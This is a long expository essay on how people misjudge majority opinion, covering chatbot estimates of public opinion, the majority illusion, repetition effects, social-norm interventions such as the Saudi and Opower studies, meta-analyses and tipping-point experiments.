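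The comparison was uneven because the models predicted the average rating, while people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of the shared standard. Pluralistic ignorance is a reason to doubt this, since people's own attitudes can differ from what they think the norm is. The models' predictions were still very good, but some were oddly wrong. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, and people rated it 6.4. The models also tended to make the same errors, so asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first one's answer.

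Models do worse at estimating political opinion. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compares models' estimates with polls from the 2024 US presidential election. Many models estimated that 60–80% of the public or more viewed Kamala Harris favourably, when polls showed a nearly even split. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller and changed direction depending on the poll. The overestimates for Harris could come from a skewed sample of writing about her in the training data rather than from projection. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) uses data from a 2020 national election survey and finds that models also reproduce the spread of opinion within social groups badly and drift towards the dominant view.

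A model may not have a single estimate of how a group would answer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the percentages a model states for a group with the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers when it responds as a member of that group. The two can differ on which answer is most common.

### Asking a chatbot what most people think

When a friend says what most people think, a listener can allow for the friend's politics, but this is harder to do with a chatbot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found that models' errors closely resembled those people had made before ChatGPT existed. It argues that people often see AI as objective, so a model that shares their bias may entrench it, whereas a colleague who disagreed would have challenged it. If the same holds for estimates of public opinion, a user who overestimates support for their own view could mistake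 a chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation.

The wording of the question also matters. In Powdthavee and Geiger's study, Claude was good at predicting people's guesses about support for climate action, but those guesses were far too low. A chatbot that gave such a figure as the actual level of support would repeat the public's mistake.

For large populations, a user can ask for a recent poll and check its date and wording. That won't help the office worker who wants to know whether colleagues dislike the evening rule. Unless someone has given the chatbot information about that office, it can only describe employees in general.

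## How visible opinions turn into a perceived majority

For most questions about what other people think, nobody has run a poll, so people judge from the opinions they come across, such as comments under a post or messages in the staff chat. They use the share of visible opinions that favour a view, *v*, to estimate the share of people who hold it, *p*. This works well if everyone is equally visible and speaks independently. Otherwise *v* can be far from *p* even if nobody lies about their views.

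### People who post more than others

Suppose that a share *p* of a group holds a view and posts *r* times as often as everyone else. If every post expresses its writer's view, the share of posts in favour is

*v* = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

If 10% of people hold the view and each posts nine times as often as everyone else, *v* is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or 50%. A reader who counts each post as a different person will think the group is evenly split, although 90% of it disagrees. A minority writes half of all posts when *r* equals (1 − *p*)/*p*, so 5% of a group would have to post 19 times as often as the others to write half. In the office, the 30 supporters of the evening rule would write 56% of the messages about it if each wrote three times as many as each opponent.

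In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) at Stanford tested whether people account for some users posting much more than others. They ran three studies with 1,090 people in total. Participants read how earlier research had used Google software to identify severely toxic comments on Reddit, then guessed what share of active accounts had posted at least one such comment in 18 months. The average guess was about 43%, while the true figure was 3.1%.

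In the first study, participants also estimated how much of Reddit's content, toxic or not, came from these accounts. Their average guess was 38%, close to the true 33%, but they also guessed that these accounts made up 38% of all accounts, when the true share was 3.1%. For 3.1% of accounts to produce a third of the content, *r* must be about 16. The participants' guesses imply an *r* of about 1, as if these accounts posted no more than others.

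Participants understood what counted as toxic. In the second study, 185 people accurately judged which of 20 comments the software would label severely toxic, yet all but eight overestimated the share of accounts that had posted such comments. A looser definition would shrink the error but not remove it. Under the loosest one that Lee and colleagues tried, 33% of accounts had posted something toxic, about 8 points below the average guess.

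It is less clear that seeing many toxic posts caused the error. People who spent more time on Reddit were neither more nor less accurate. Participants also gave fairly similar guesses for very different quantities. They thought that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news (the true figure was 8.5%) and that 37% had shared at least ten false articles (the true figure was under 0.5%). Lee and colleagues mention that participants may have leaned towards the middle of the scale when guessing.

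The belief seems to affect how people see their country. In the third study, participants who learned the true figures felt better and saw less moral decline in the United States than those who read about Reddit's history. Their general trust in other people did not change.

Commenters can also differ from the people who stay silent. In *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) advertised posts from the racial justice organisation Color of Change to about 131,000 Facebook users. In strongly Democratic areas, only about three in eight comments supported the posts, but roughly 95% of reactions were likes, hearts or "care" symbols. In strongly Republican areas, the figures were about 23% and 93%. Someone who read the comments and someone who looked at the reactions would get opposite impressions of the same audience. Neither impression would be reliable, because about nine in ten of the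 people reached did not respond, and Facebook's software had selected people likely to respond.

### People with more contacts

Some people's opinions are also visible to more of the group. In a hypothetical department of 15, three people have eight regular contacts each. The other 12 have three each, two of them well-connected people and the third another of the 12. Three of the 15 support the evening rule, so the true share is 20%.

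| Who supports the rule | Share of supporters among the contacts of the 12 | Share among the contacts of the well-connected three |
|---|---|---|
| The well-connected three | 67% | 0% |
| Three of the 12 | At most 33% | At most 38% |

In the first case, 12 of 15 people see a two-thirds majority for a rule that only a fifth of the department supports. In the second, nobody sees a majority for it. *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) named the first effect the majority illusion.

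The posting formula partly explains this if *r* is the ratio of contacts instead of posts. In the first case, each supporter has 8/3 times as many contacts as each of the others, so supporters make up 40% of the entries across all contact lists. Their share rises to 67% on the lists of the 12 who disagree, because supporters are connected only to those 12 and not to one another.

In an example from Lerman and colleagues, three people in a network of 14 have some trait. When one set of three has it, all of the other 11 see it in at least half of their contacts, but when a different set has it, none of the other 11 do. In simulated networks of 10,000 people, a trait that 5% of people had could look like a majority trait to 60–80% of the network. The illusion was strongest when a few people had very many contacts, had the trait, and were connected mostly to people with few contacts.

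These figures show what is possible but don't measure how often it happens. Lerman and colleagues also used real networks, including one of links between political blogs, but they chose which members had the trait. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) likewise picks eight of the 34 members of a real karate club and supposes that they hold an unpopular belief. In that case, 24 of the other 26 see the belief in at least half of their friends, but nobody asked the members what they thought the rest of the club believed.

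The model also leaves out a person's own opinion. If each of the 12 colleagues counted themselves, they would see two supporters among four people, an even split. Evidence on false consensus suggests that people give their own opinion a lot of weight, so the illusion should be weaker than a count of their contacts alone would imply.

A platform that knew everyone's opinion could find the illusion by counting. It is harder to tell whether a network is vulnerable, meaning that some distribution of opinions would mislead a given share of its members. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026) cites a proof that this problem is NP-complete, even if nobody has more than six contacts. This means that no known method solves it quickly for every large network.

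### One voice heard several times

Ten people who repeat a claim from the same article provide less evidence than ten who reached it independently. Treating related reports as independent is called correlation neglect. The simplest case is counting one person's repetitions of a claim as separate reports.

In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) asked 177 students to read comments about preserving open space from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners. Some read three supportive statements from three people, some read the same three from one person, and some read only one. The students then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners supported preserving open space.

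| What students read | Average estimate of support | Estimate from the formula (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One statement from one person | 57% | 67% |
| Three statements from one person | 66% | 67% |
| Three statements from three people | 72% | 80% |

The last column uses the formula from the discussion of false consensus, which counts people rather than statements, so one person's repetition should add nothing. In fact it raised the estimate by 9 points, while two further people raised it by 15. Weaver and colleagues summarise their experiments by saying that one person's repetition had 90% of the effect of three people, but that compares the estimates themselves. Measured by the increase over a single statement, repetition had about 59% of the effect here. Different people still raised the estimate more than one person's repetition did, which is one reason why AI accounts that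 pose as different people matter.

Someone who repeats a point might know that others agree, so the students could have been reasoning sensibly. To rule this out, the researchers showed 305 other students an email from a member of an invented Belgian party, either once or three times, with the repeats made to look like a quirk of the email software. Estimated support was 38% with one copy and 44% with three. The difference remained among students who knew that all the copies came from one person. Weaver and colleagues attribute it to familiarity, which makes an opinion come to mind easily and therefore seem common.

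Knowing a group's views offers some protection against mistaking one member's repeated opinion for a common one. In another experiment, repetition raised estimates for the invented party from 43% to 63%, but made no reliable difference when the speaker was a Republican, because students already had an idea of what Republicans thought. This protection may not last, as an experiment at Princeton suggests. Most students there opposed creating professional schools, and one student's repeated support for them had no reliable effect on estimates of campus opinion among students who answered immediately. Among those who first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article, repetition raised the estimate from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale.

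### What one false vote can do

Ratings can also depend on earlier ratings. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes a five-month experiment on a news discussion site similar to Reddit. It covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave some new comments one false up-vote, gave others one false down-vote, and left the rest alone. Because good comments attract votes anyway, the random assignment was needed to separate the effect of the false vote from the effect of comment quality.

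The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. False down-votes attracted more down-votes, but other users corrected them with up-votes, and the two effects cancelled out. The false up-votes had a lasting effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

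The experiment measured votes, not beliefs about the majority. A single up-vote is weak evidence of what most users think, and the next person may have taken it as a sign of quality. According to Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, the researchers checked whether the false votes had merely attracted different voters and found little sign of this. The same kinds of users voted more favourably, so at least some of the effect came from changed judgements of the comments.

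The result still matters for perceived consensus, because a later reader may take a score of 10 for ten independent judgements even though the first vote influenced the other nine. It does not show whether readers then conclude that most people agree. The "most read" label in Geber and Stahel's experiment did not change perceived norms, but such a label indicates only that people read a post, not that they liked it.

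### Two comments under a Facebook post

Donati and Song came closer to testing the whole process, from visible opinions to beliefs about others. In spring 2025 they showed 1,054,015 Facebook users a Color of Change post about environmental justice. The post appeared with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Real users had written the comments during the earlier campaign, and software hid any new ones.

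Without comments, 0.485% of users engaged with the post in any way. Opposing comments raised this by 0.087 percentage points and supportive ones by 0.047. Opposing comments also increased reactions, comments and shares by about 45%, though from a base of only 0.020%. Most of these extra responses supported the post. Visible opposition may therefore have prompted some supporters to speak up, rather than silencing them as the spiral of silence would predict.

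The sample size is a little misleading because Facebook users had to click to see the comments. Fewer than 0.6% of users interacted with the post, so only a few thousand people can have read them. The experiment also recorded only what users did on Facebook, not their attitudes or their beliefs about others.

Donati and Song recruited 5,077 Americans through the survey site Prolific and analysed the 3,868 who passed an attention check and finished. Each person saw three posts, which had either no comments, two supportive comments each, or two opposing comments each. Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the organisation's position by about 0.13 standard deviations. They also reduced the share of people who pledged part of a possible lottery prize to the organisation from 73% to 67.5%. Supportive comments had no significant effect on attitudes or pledges.

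This follow-up did measure perceived norms, by asking participants to guess what percentage of people in the study agreed that Black people could be as well off as white people "if they would only try harder". The measure was planned from the start. *The Impact of Social Media Comments on Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behavior* (2026), the study's registration, lists such second-order beliefs as a possible mechanism. Opposing comments lowered Democrats' estimates of the share of people with progressive views. The shift was smaller among Republicans and absent among Independents.

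A change in perceived norms is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect on donations. If it did, donations should have fallen most among Democrats, but they fell by 6.9% among Democrats and 13.3% among Republicans. Donati and Song, however, describe the effects as broadly similar across groups. They consider their evidence on norms suggestive, and think that the arguments in the comments, or doubts about the organisation, may also have reduced donations.

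The norm question was also a demanding test because it asked about a general racial attitude among survey participants, not about how Facebook users felt about the posts. People could have concluded that most commenters were hostile without changing their answer. Participants also had little financial incentive to be accurate, since they could earn up to $1 but lost only 4 cents for a guess 20 points off.

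### Persuasion or a perceived majority

A comment gives readers an argument and shows them that at least one person holds the view. Asking readers for both their own opinion and their estimate of others' opinions doesn't fully separate these two influences, because the opinion and the estimate can affect each other. A reader persuaded by the argument may assume that others agree with it, and a reader who believes most people hold a view may adopt it.

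An experiment can separate them by changing the number of voices while keeping the arguments the same. Weaver and colleagues did this by attributing the same three statements to either one homeowner or three, so the 6-point difference in estimated support must come from the number of people. They also cite a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty, in which three arguments from one student persuaded others no more than one argument did. Repetition may therefore change what people think others believe without changing their own opinion, but no one in the 1981 experiment estimated what other students thought.

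Researchers can also keep the comments but remove their value as evidence of what the majority thinks, for example by telling readers that someone deliberately picked two comments from one side. If attitudes still changed as much, the comments' content would be the likelier cause. Donati and Song had no such condition, so they can't say how much of the change in attitudes came from the content and how much from the perceived majority.

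A researcher could show the office staff three arguments for the evening rule, signed by either one colleague or three. If three signatures raised staff's estimates of support more than one did, they would be responding to the number of colleagues. If their own opinion of the rule improved equally in both cases, the arguments would be the more likely cause of that improvement.

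## What happens when people are told the true norm

If people hold back because they misjudge the majority, telling them the truth should change what they do. Social-norm interventions, which tell people what others do or approve of, are based on this idea. The organisers first survey people's own opinions or behaviour, which gives *p*, and their guesses about everyone else's, which gives *q*. They then announce *p* and expect behaviour to change.

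In the office, a manager could publish the result of a secret ballot showing that 70 of the 100 staff dislike the evening rule. Suppose 60% of those opponents believe the result, half of the believers were waiting for a majority before ignoring a message, and half of that group can do so without getting into trouble. Then 15% of the opponents (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) change their behaviour. An accurate correction can therefore have a small effect even when the gap between the perceived and true norm was large.

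### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested a correction on 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. Each session had 30 men from the same area, who on average knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men earned money for accurately guessing how many others in their session had agreed, but about three quarters guessed too low.

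Half of the men, chosen at random, then learned the true number for their session. At the end, every participant chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the men who had learned the number chose the app, compared with 23% of those who had not. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated support, whose sign-ups rose from 21% to about 33%. Among the others, 31% signed up without the information, and learning the number made no difference. We would expect this pattern if the information worked by correcting an error.

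Persuading opponents that women should work does not appear to explain the effect, since only 65 men had opposed it and the estimated effect was the same without them. To check whether the men had overstated their own support, the researchers ran a list experiment, which hides individual answers, in a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. It estimated support at 80%, compared with 82% when they asked directly.

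Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the participants. Those who had learned the true number still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support than the other men did. About 16% of them said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men, and about 6% reported an interview, compared with 1%. More of their wives also had a job outside the home, but the sample was too small to distinguish that increase from chance. The husbands reported all of these outcomes, and a man who has heard that his neighbours approve of working women may be more willing to mention his wife's application.

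A second experiment avoided this problem by using a company's records. A Saudi survey firm offered about 300 women a one-day job, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first read that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. Of these women, 33% chose the mall job and 26% turned up to do it, compared with 18% and 15% of the others. The information changed their behavior, although a one-day job is a much smaller step than a permanent one.

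### Household electricity

The Saudi message was about what others approve of. A message about what others do can have an unwanted effect, because some people already do better than average. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, left notes on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California. Each note gave the household's daily electricity use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. On half of the notes, a researcher also drew a happy face if the household used less than average or a sad face if it used more.

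| Earlier use | Note | Before (kWh a day) | In the following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Light users who saw only the average increased their consumption, but those who also got a happy face showed no reliable change. Schultz and colleagues concluded that people move towards a descriptive norm from both above and below, and that approval keeps those who are already doing well from moving towards it.

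But the experiment had no group without feedback. A household that happened to use little electricity in the first two weeks would probably have used more the next week anyway, so chance could explain part of the movement towards the average. That drift can't explain why the two groups of light users differed, since they started at nearly the same level. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts that difference at about 1.4 standard errors in the first week and 2 over the next three weeks. The happy face probably helped, but this is modest evidence for one of the most cited findings in psychology.

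The company Opower built the same comparison, including the smiling faces, into letters for electricity customers. *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2009) analysed a trial with 78,492 households in Minnesota, about half of which received the letters. The households that received them used 1.9–2.0% less electricity than the rest. Among those that got a letter every three months, almost half of the effect faded before the next one arrived. Surveys suggested that people were mostly doing things they already knew would save energy, such as turning off lights, so the letters may have worked partly as reminders. Every letter also contained energy-saving tips, and Allcott could not tell how much of the effect came from the comparison with neighbours.

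The published version of the paper, Allcott (2011), covers 600,000 households across the United States and again reports an average saving of 2.0%, as much as a short-run price rise of 11–20% would achieve. *Opower*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that the letters did not raise consumption even among households that already used little. Households whose letters stopped after two years still saved about 0.6 kWh a day, although households that kept receiving them saved 50–60% more.

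Some customers responded differently from the average. In a 2018 look back at their experiment, Schultz and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who found that some politically conservative households used more electricity after receiving the letters. These were heavy users who did not donate to environmental groups or pay for renewable energy. They may have seen saving energy as the norm of a group they did not want to resemble.

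Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* found that predictions based on the first ten Opower trials substantially overestimated savings in the next 101. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had adopted the programme first, and had started with the customers who used the most electricity.

### Drinking campaigns and changing norms

Universities adopted the approach to reduce drinking, encouraged by findings like Prentice and Miller's at Princeton. Schultz and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which nearly half of 746 American colleges had run a social-norm campaign against binge drinking. Some campaigns reduced drinking, others had little effect, and a few seem to have increased the drinking or the misperceptions they were meant to reduce.

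The electricity experiment suggests one explanation. A poster saying that most students have "four or fewer" drinks at a party may reassure a heavy drinker's worried friends, but it also implies that someone who doesn't drink is unusual. Between a fifth and nearly half of students underestimate their peers' drinking, depending on the estimate. A campaign that corrected everyone would lead these students to think their peers drink more, and perhaps to drink more themselves, while it lowered other students' estimates.

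Another problem arises when the desired behaviour is rare. Telling people that only 30% of their neighbours have cut down on meat may discourage them from doing the same. In 2017, Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton proposed telling people about the trend instead, which they called a dynamic norm. An example is that more and more people are eating less meat. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, an article on attempts to reduce meat eating, quotes their two explanations for why this might work. People may conform in advance to what they expect to become normal, or they may conclude from others' success that change is easier than they had thought. The article describes the effects on meat eating as small and mostly null.

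### Averages across many studies

To combine studies of meat, electricity and alcohol, researchers express each effect in standard deviations:

*d* = (average with the message − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation of electricity use among the San Marcos households was 47% of the average. If use varied as much among Opower's customers, their 2% saving would be a *d* of only about 0.04. An effect can therefore be useful to an electricity company even when its *d* is close to zero.

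The newest results, from *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026), show small effects. Across 79 studies of dynamic norms and environmental behaviour, correlations were 0.03 to 0.10, roughly equivalent to a *d* of 0.06 to 0.20. Messages worked better when they described change over a shorter period and when they mentioned approval as well as behaviour.

Even small averages can be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Small studies are especially vulnerable, since their estimates vary widely and only the large ones reach statistical significance. One way to correct for this is to fit a line through the results,

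*dᵢ* = *b₀* + *b₁* × *SEᵢ*

where *SEᵢ* is the standard error of study *i*. The intercept *b₀* is the effect one would expect from a study so large that it had no random error. Suppose that large studies with a standard error of 0.05 find an average effect of 0.06, and small ones with a standard error of 0.25 find 0.26. The line then has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.01, so almost nothing remains after the correction. Another method estimates how much likelier significant results are to appear in print and gives more weight to the kinds of results that are missing.

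In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change after adjusting*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of attempts to promote environmentally friendly behaviour without financial incentives. When they averaged over models of both kinds, the average effect fell from 0.093 to zero. For the 32 estimates that involved comparisons with other people, it fell from 0.077 to 0.008.

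These results depend heavily on the fitted line. Small studies might find larger effects for a good reason, such as more personal contact with participants, and the line would wrongly remove that difference. When Hardaker and colleagues used only models of selective publication, the overall average was 0.064, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether there was any effect. The estimate for comparisons with other people was still only 0.021.

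Health messages follow the same pattern. Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, combined 89 randomised studies with 85,759 participants, on topics from diet to vaccination. The average effect was 0.14 before correction for publication bias and 0.01 afterwards, with a credible interval from 0.00 to 0.09. The review excluded programmes about students' drinking. Lemmel and Morina (2024), in *Efficacy of social norm interventions on addictive behaviours*, covered adults, including students, and most of the trials were about alcohol. They found an average reduction of 0.12 standard deviations across 37 trials. This is close to the uncorrected figure for health messages, so a similar correction might remove much of it too.

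Some messages may work even though the average effect is near zero. The true effects in the health studies varied with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a real effect of 0.15 in one setting would not be surprising. More importantly, only 10 of the 89 studies measured participants' beliefs about the norm before giving them the message. Many recipients may have known the figure already. In Riyadh, information had no effect on men who had not underestimated support, and a study that mixes such people with those who are wrong will find a smaller average effect. We can't tell from most of the health studies whether the messages failed to change beliefs or changed beliefs without changing behaviour.

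### Beliefs change more easily than behaviour

Bursztyn and Yang looked at both steps in their review. In every paper but one, the treatment moved people's beliefs about others in the intended direction. Studies rarely corrected beliefs completely, but about 40% moved them at least halfway to the truth, and none moved them past it. The few that used stories, training or direct experience tended to have larger effects than those that gave statistics, though these studies also differed in other ways.

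To compare changes in behaviour, they calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people who took up a behaviour because of the message among those who would not otherwise have done so. If everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group receives the message, it is

*f* = (*y*ₜ − *y*꜀) / (1 − *y*꜀)

where *y*ₜ and *y*꜀ are the shares of the two groups who do the thing. For the Saudi sign-ups this gives 0.09/0.77, or about 12%. Rates in the review ranged from 0 to 50%, and about a third exceeded 10%. Nearly all of those high rates came from studies that measured behaviour immediately after the message. Many studies that waited found rates close to zero.

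Bursztyn and Yang point out that the studies measuring behaviour immediately and those measuring it later were mostly different studies on different subjects, so comparing them doesn't establish that the effects wear off. The studies that measured behaviour later were more likely to be about politics, where behaviour may be harder to change in the first place. Very few measured it at both times. When a study finds a weak effect later, it is also unclear whether people have gone back to their old beliefs or have kept the new ones without acting on them. The Saudi experiment is a partial exception to the pattern. Applying the same formula to the job applications that husbands reported months later gives 0.10/0.94, or about 11%, almost the same as for the sign-ups.

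### If the figure is false

None of these steps requires the announced figure to be true. Suppose that someone who hears a figure *m* moves part of the way towards it:

*q*(new) = *q* + *w*(*m* − *q*)

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is how much they trust the figure. An office worker who thinks that 30% of colleagues dislike the evening rule, and whose *w* is 0.5, would move to 50% after hearing the true result of 70%. The same person would move to 20% after hearing an invented result of 10%. The evidence on corrections therefore gives some reason to expect that false figures would also change beliefs, and that behaviour would often change much less.

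A liar has an advantage over an honest campaigner because the liar can choose *m*. Honest campaigners use dynamic norms, which describe a trend, because the true current figure is sometimes discouraging. Someone willing to invent a majority doesn't need them, though an invented trend might still be useful because it is harder to check than a claim about what most people do now. The honest campaigner has real data, so a doubtful listener can ask how the survey was done, and another survey should produce a similar result.

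Everyday experience should also help people learn the true norm, at least where they talk about it. Saudi men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives had very small misperceptions, while those who rarely did had very large ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people who talk often and frankly would be unlikely to keep believing a false figure. Few people know how much electricity their neighbours use, so if Opower had inflated the neighbourhood average, hardly any customer could have noticed. A false figure is also less likely to be detected if it matches an existing mistake. A claim that most Saudi men oppose women working would have matched what many of them already believed, and it would have gone unchallenged because they didn't discuss the subject.

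Like the typical study in Bursztyn and Yang's review, the Saudi and electricity experiments gave people true figures, so they can't show how well false figures would work. Muchnik and colleagues' experiment used false votes and Geber and Stahel's used popularity labels, but neither compared a false norm with a true one.

A direct comparison of true and false figures would need both to be equally far from what people already think. If 70% of a population held a view and the average guess was 50%, researchers could tell one random group 70%, another 30%, and a third nothing, then ask everyone for new estimates the same day and again some months later. If both figures moved estimates by the same amount at first but the effect of the false one faded faster, experience would be the likely reason. But researchers normally have to tell participants about a deception afterwards, and leaving people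 misinformed for months is hard to justify. A shorter delay, or a topic with little at stake, would make the experiment more acceptable but less informative about lasting campaigns.

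## When beliefs about norms hold and when they give way

Suppose that an office worker who thinks 30% of colleagues dislike the evening rule hears an invented figure of 10% and lowers their estimate to 20%. Three months later, the estimate has drifted back to 24%. The worker then learns that someone made the figure up, and settles on 28%. Whether this belief is stable depends on what one measures:

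- How far it moved for the information given. The estimate went half of the way to the announced figure, since (30 − 20)/(30 − 10) = 0.5.
- How long the change lasted. After three months, (30 − 24)/(30 − 20), or 60%, of it remained.
- Whether correction restored the old belief. The correction removed (28 − 24)/(30 − 24), or two thirds, of the remaining change.

Someone who believes every figure they hear will change their estimate a lot at first, but may also return completely to their original estimate after a correction. Estimates can also change for unrelated reasons, so researchers should subtract the change in a comparison group that heard no figure. Most studies have measured only the initial change, and the least is known about the effects of correction.

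These measures describe what people believe, but behavior also depends on how people react to one another. In those interactions, a tiny change can have a very large effect or none.

### How one person can stop a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

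If one person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, someone would still break the window, but nobody would be willing to go second, and the riot would end with one rioter. Newspapers would report a lone troublemaker among solid citizens instead of a crowd of radicals, although 99 of the 100 people would have the same thresholds as before.

The general rule is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

where *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd rioting at time *t* and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. If 60% are rioting now, the next step brings in everyone with a threshold of up to 60%. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation just below 12.2, about six people rioted, and just above it nearly everyone did.

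Friendship and chance also matter. If people give friends twice the weight of strangers, someone with a threshold of 50% may join a riot when only 48 of 100 people are rioting, provided enough of the 48 are friends. If crowds of 100 formed at random in a city with evenly spread thresholds, about half would have no rioters or just one, because by chance they lacked an instigator or a first follower.

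Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make such cascades more predictable. This may be because one person acting on impulse can restart a stalled cascade. If anyone else had joined on impulse in the crowd that stopped at one rioter, the people with threshold 2 would have joined too, and the riot would have grown to 100.

A rumour that a second person had joined would have the same effect. Both people with threshold 2 would join, making three real rioters. The riot would then no longer depend on the rumour, so disproving it an hour later would not send anyone home.

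### Why a solid norm can be fragile

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used preference falsification to explain why major revolutions take people by surprise. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable and still lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size, even one caused by a trivial event. Kuran later applied the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people's silence had misled everyone, including themselves, about how likely an uprising was to succeed.

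Two countries could each have 1% of people openly opposing the government but differ in how readily others would join them. In one, the other people's thresholds run 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and so on, as in Granovetter's second crowd. In the other, nobody else will speak up until 40% have done so. Both countries look equally calm, but an incident that raises visible opposition to 2% brings down only the first government. A secret poll might not reveal the difference, because thresholds depend on people's fears as well as their opinions.

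The same reasoning applies to the office, where the 70 silent opponents might all be waiting for two colleagues to speak up first, or for 50 to do so. The theory's weakness is that it can fit almost any revolution afterwards, because nobody measured the thresholds beforehand. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating a norm themselves and controlling the pressure on it.

### A committed minority

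In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people and placed them in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players saw the same picture of a face and each chose a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, but every group soon settled on a single name.

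The researchers then introduced accomplices who always used a different name. In five groups the accomplices made up less than 25% of the total, and in the other five between 25% and 31%. With the smaller minorities, an average of 6% of ordinary players were using the new name in the final round, and players who switched eventually went back to the old one. With the larger minorities, between 72% and 100% of players in each group adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more accomplice than the minority that failed.

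Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which players remember about their last 12 partners and choose the name that has worked best. Suppose a player switches after meeting the new name at least seven times in 12 rounds. If accomplices make up 15% of the group and nobody else has switched, a player's chance of switching is about 1 in 1,500. At 25% it is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches makes others more likely to switch, so the new name can spread before the first to adopt it return to the old one.

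The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%, so the tipping point in this game was somewhere around 21–25%. Earlier models had suggested that 10% would be enough, while observers of women's roles in organisations had proposed 30% or 40%. The accomplices were following instructions rather than acting on sincere beliefs, and the other players couldn't tell.

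### When tipping fails

A group may keep an old norm even when everyone would gain from dropping it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied this with 1,020 students in 54 "societies", most with 20 members. Students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue. Over time, randomly chosen students began to earn more from green, one after another, until all of them did. When a pair chose different colours, each student paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the society choosing the colour that student had not chosen. The first students to try green therefore paid the most.

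Let *b* be the extra benefit of choosing the colour one prefers, *p* the maximum penalty, and *x* the share choosing green. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, a green player meets a blue one with probability 1 − *x* and then pays *p*(1 − *x*), an average of *p*(1 − *x*)². A blue player pays *px*² on average. The difference is *p*(1 − 2*x*), and green becomes worthwhile once this falls to *b*, which happens at

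*x* = 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*

This tipping threshold is 43% when the penalty is seven times the benefit and 30% when the penalty is two and a half times the benefit. Some people will switch earlier because they expect others to follow them. Allowing for this, Andreoni and colleagues predicted that societies would change if the threshold was below about 35% and stay with blue if it was higher.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
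|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline with a poll on preferred colour | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline with information on preferences in other societies | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline with fewer members | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with a reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
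| Baseline with instant information on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

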